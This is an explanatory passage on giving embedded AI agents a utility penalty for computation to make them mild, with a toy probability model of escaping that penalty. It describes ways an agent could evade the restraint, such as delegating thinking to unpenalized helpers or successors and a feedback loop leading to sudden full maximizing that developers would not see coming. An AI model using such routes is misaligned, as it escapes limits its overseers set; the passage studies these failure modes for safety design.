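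An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It thinks on a physical computer in that world, so its utility function can subtract a penalty for each computation. This gives the agent a reason to take the first option that is good enough. Ways around the penalty are probably unusual, so an agent that searches only briefly is less likely to find them. Even a badly designed penalty might therefore discourage the agent from searching long enough to find a way around it.

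A small model shows how this could work. Suppose the agent considers options in random order and takes the first acceptable one. If 30% of options are acceptable and ordinary, and another 0.3% would let it escape the penalty, the chance that it escapes is

0.3 / (30 + 0.3) ≈ 1%

A weaker penalty would make the agent more demanding. If only 3% of ordinary options were acceptable, the chance of escape would rise to 0.3 / 3.3, or about 9%. An agent that compared every option would always escape if escaping had the highest score.

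The most obvious way for an agent to escape a penalty on thinking is to delegate. If the penalty covers only the agent's own thinking, the agent can move that thinking to another computer or build a helper that has no penalty. A reader of Kinniment's post raised this objection, and Kinniment agrees that a penalty without such gaps is very hard to define. The penalty would have to cover the agent's helpers and successors, but it couldn't cover all the future thinking that people do because of the agent's actions.

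The protection also has to work at every step, because an agent that escapes the penalty for thinking even once goes back to searching without restraint. Small chances of escape add up, as they do for an agent that software keeps waking. A 1% chance per step comes to about 10% after 10 steps and 63% (1 − 0.99^100) after 100. Keeping the total below 1% over 100 steps would require a chance of about one in ten thousand per step.

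Assuming a constant chance of escape may be too optimistic. A partial escape lowers the penalty on thinking, so the agent searches harder at the next step and becomes more likely to find a bigger gap. Kinniment warns that this feedback could cause a sudden switch from mild behavior to full maximizing. Developers who had watched the agent behave well for a long time might have no warning.

If the penalty does hold, the agent has a reason to stop completely once the penalty for further computation exceeds what it could gain. Its best option is then to use as little computing power as possible, which might include switching itself off. An agent solving puzzles of increasing difficulty might check its answers a few times and shut down. If the penalty were high enough or the puzzles hard enough, it might give up before it started, so a badly chosen penalty would make the agent do too little instead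 of too much.

Kinniment sees another possible advantage over satisficers. The agent is still a maximizer whose mildness comes from its values, so it has no separate stopping rule that it might want to remove. This could make the design reflectively stable by default, at least in a simple model. But the agent still has no reason to avoid using a helper that thinks without limit, as long as the helper's thinking doesn't count against the agent.

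In practice, it is also hard to penalize deliberation without penalizing the work itself. A penalty on all computation discourages the shop's agent from deliberating too long, but also from running the program that merges the files. The agent might then favor a simple plan over a better one that needs more computation.

Developers have built simple penalties on effort, including those in Graves's network with adaptive computation time and in the 2025 reward that treats a requested reasoning length as a maximum. Both reduce effort, but neither restricts how an agent uses the thinking it is allowed, so neither would stop a harmful plan that is quick to find.

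Under a limit on the number of reasoning steps, the s1 language model wrote longer steps, and the limit didn't count their length. That loophole was harmless, but delegating to other agents creates a larger one. If a reward counts only the main agent's tokens, training will favor handing work to other agents. A limit on total spending would close this loophole, as long as it included the other agents' costs.
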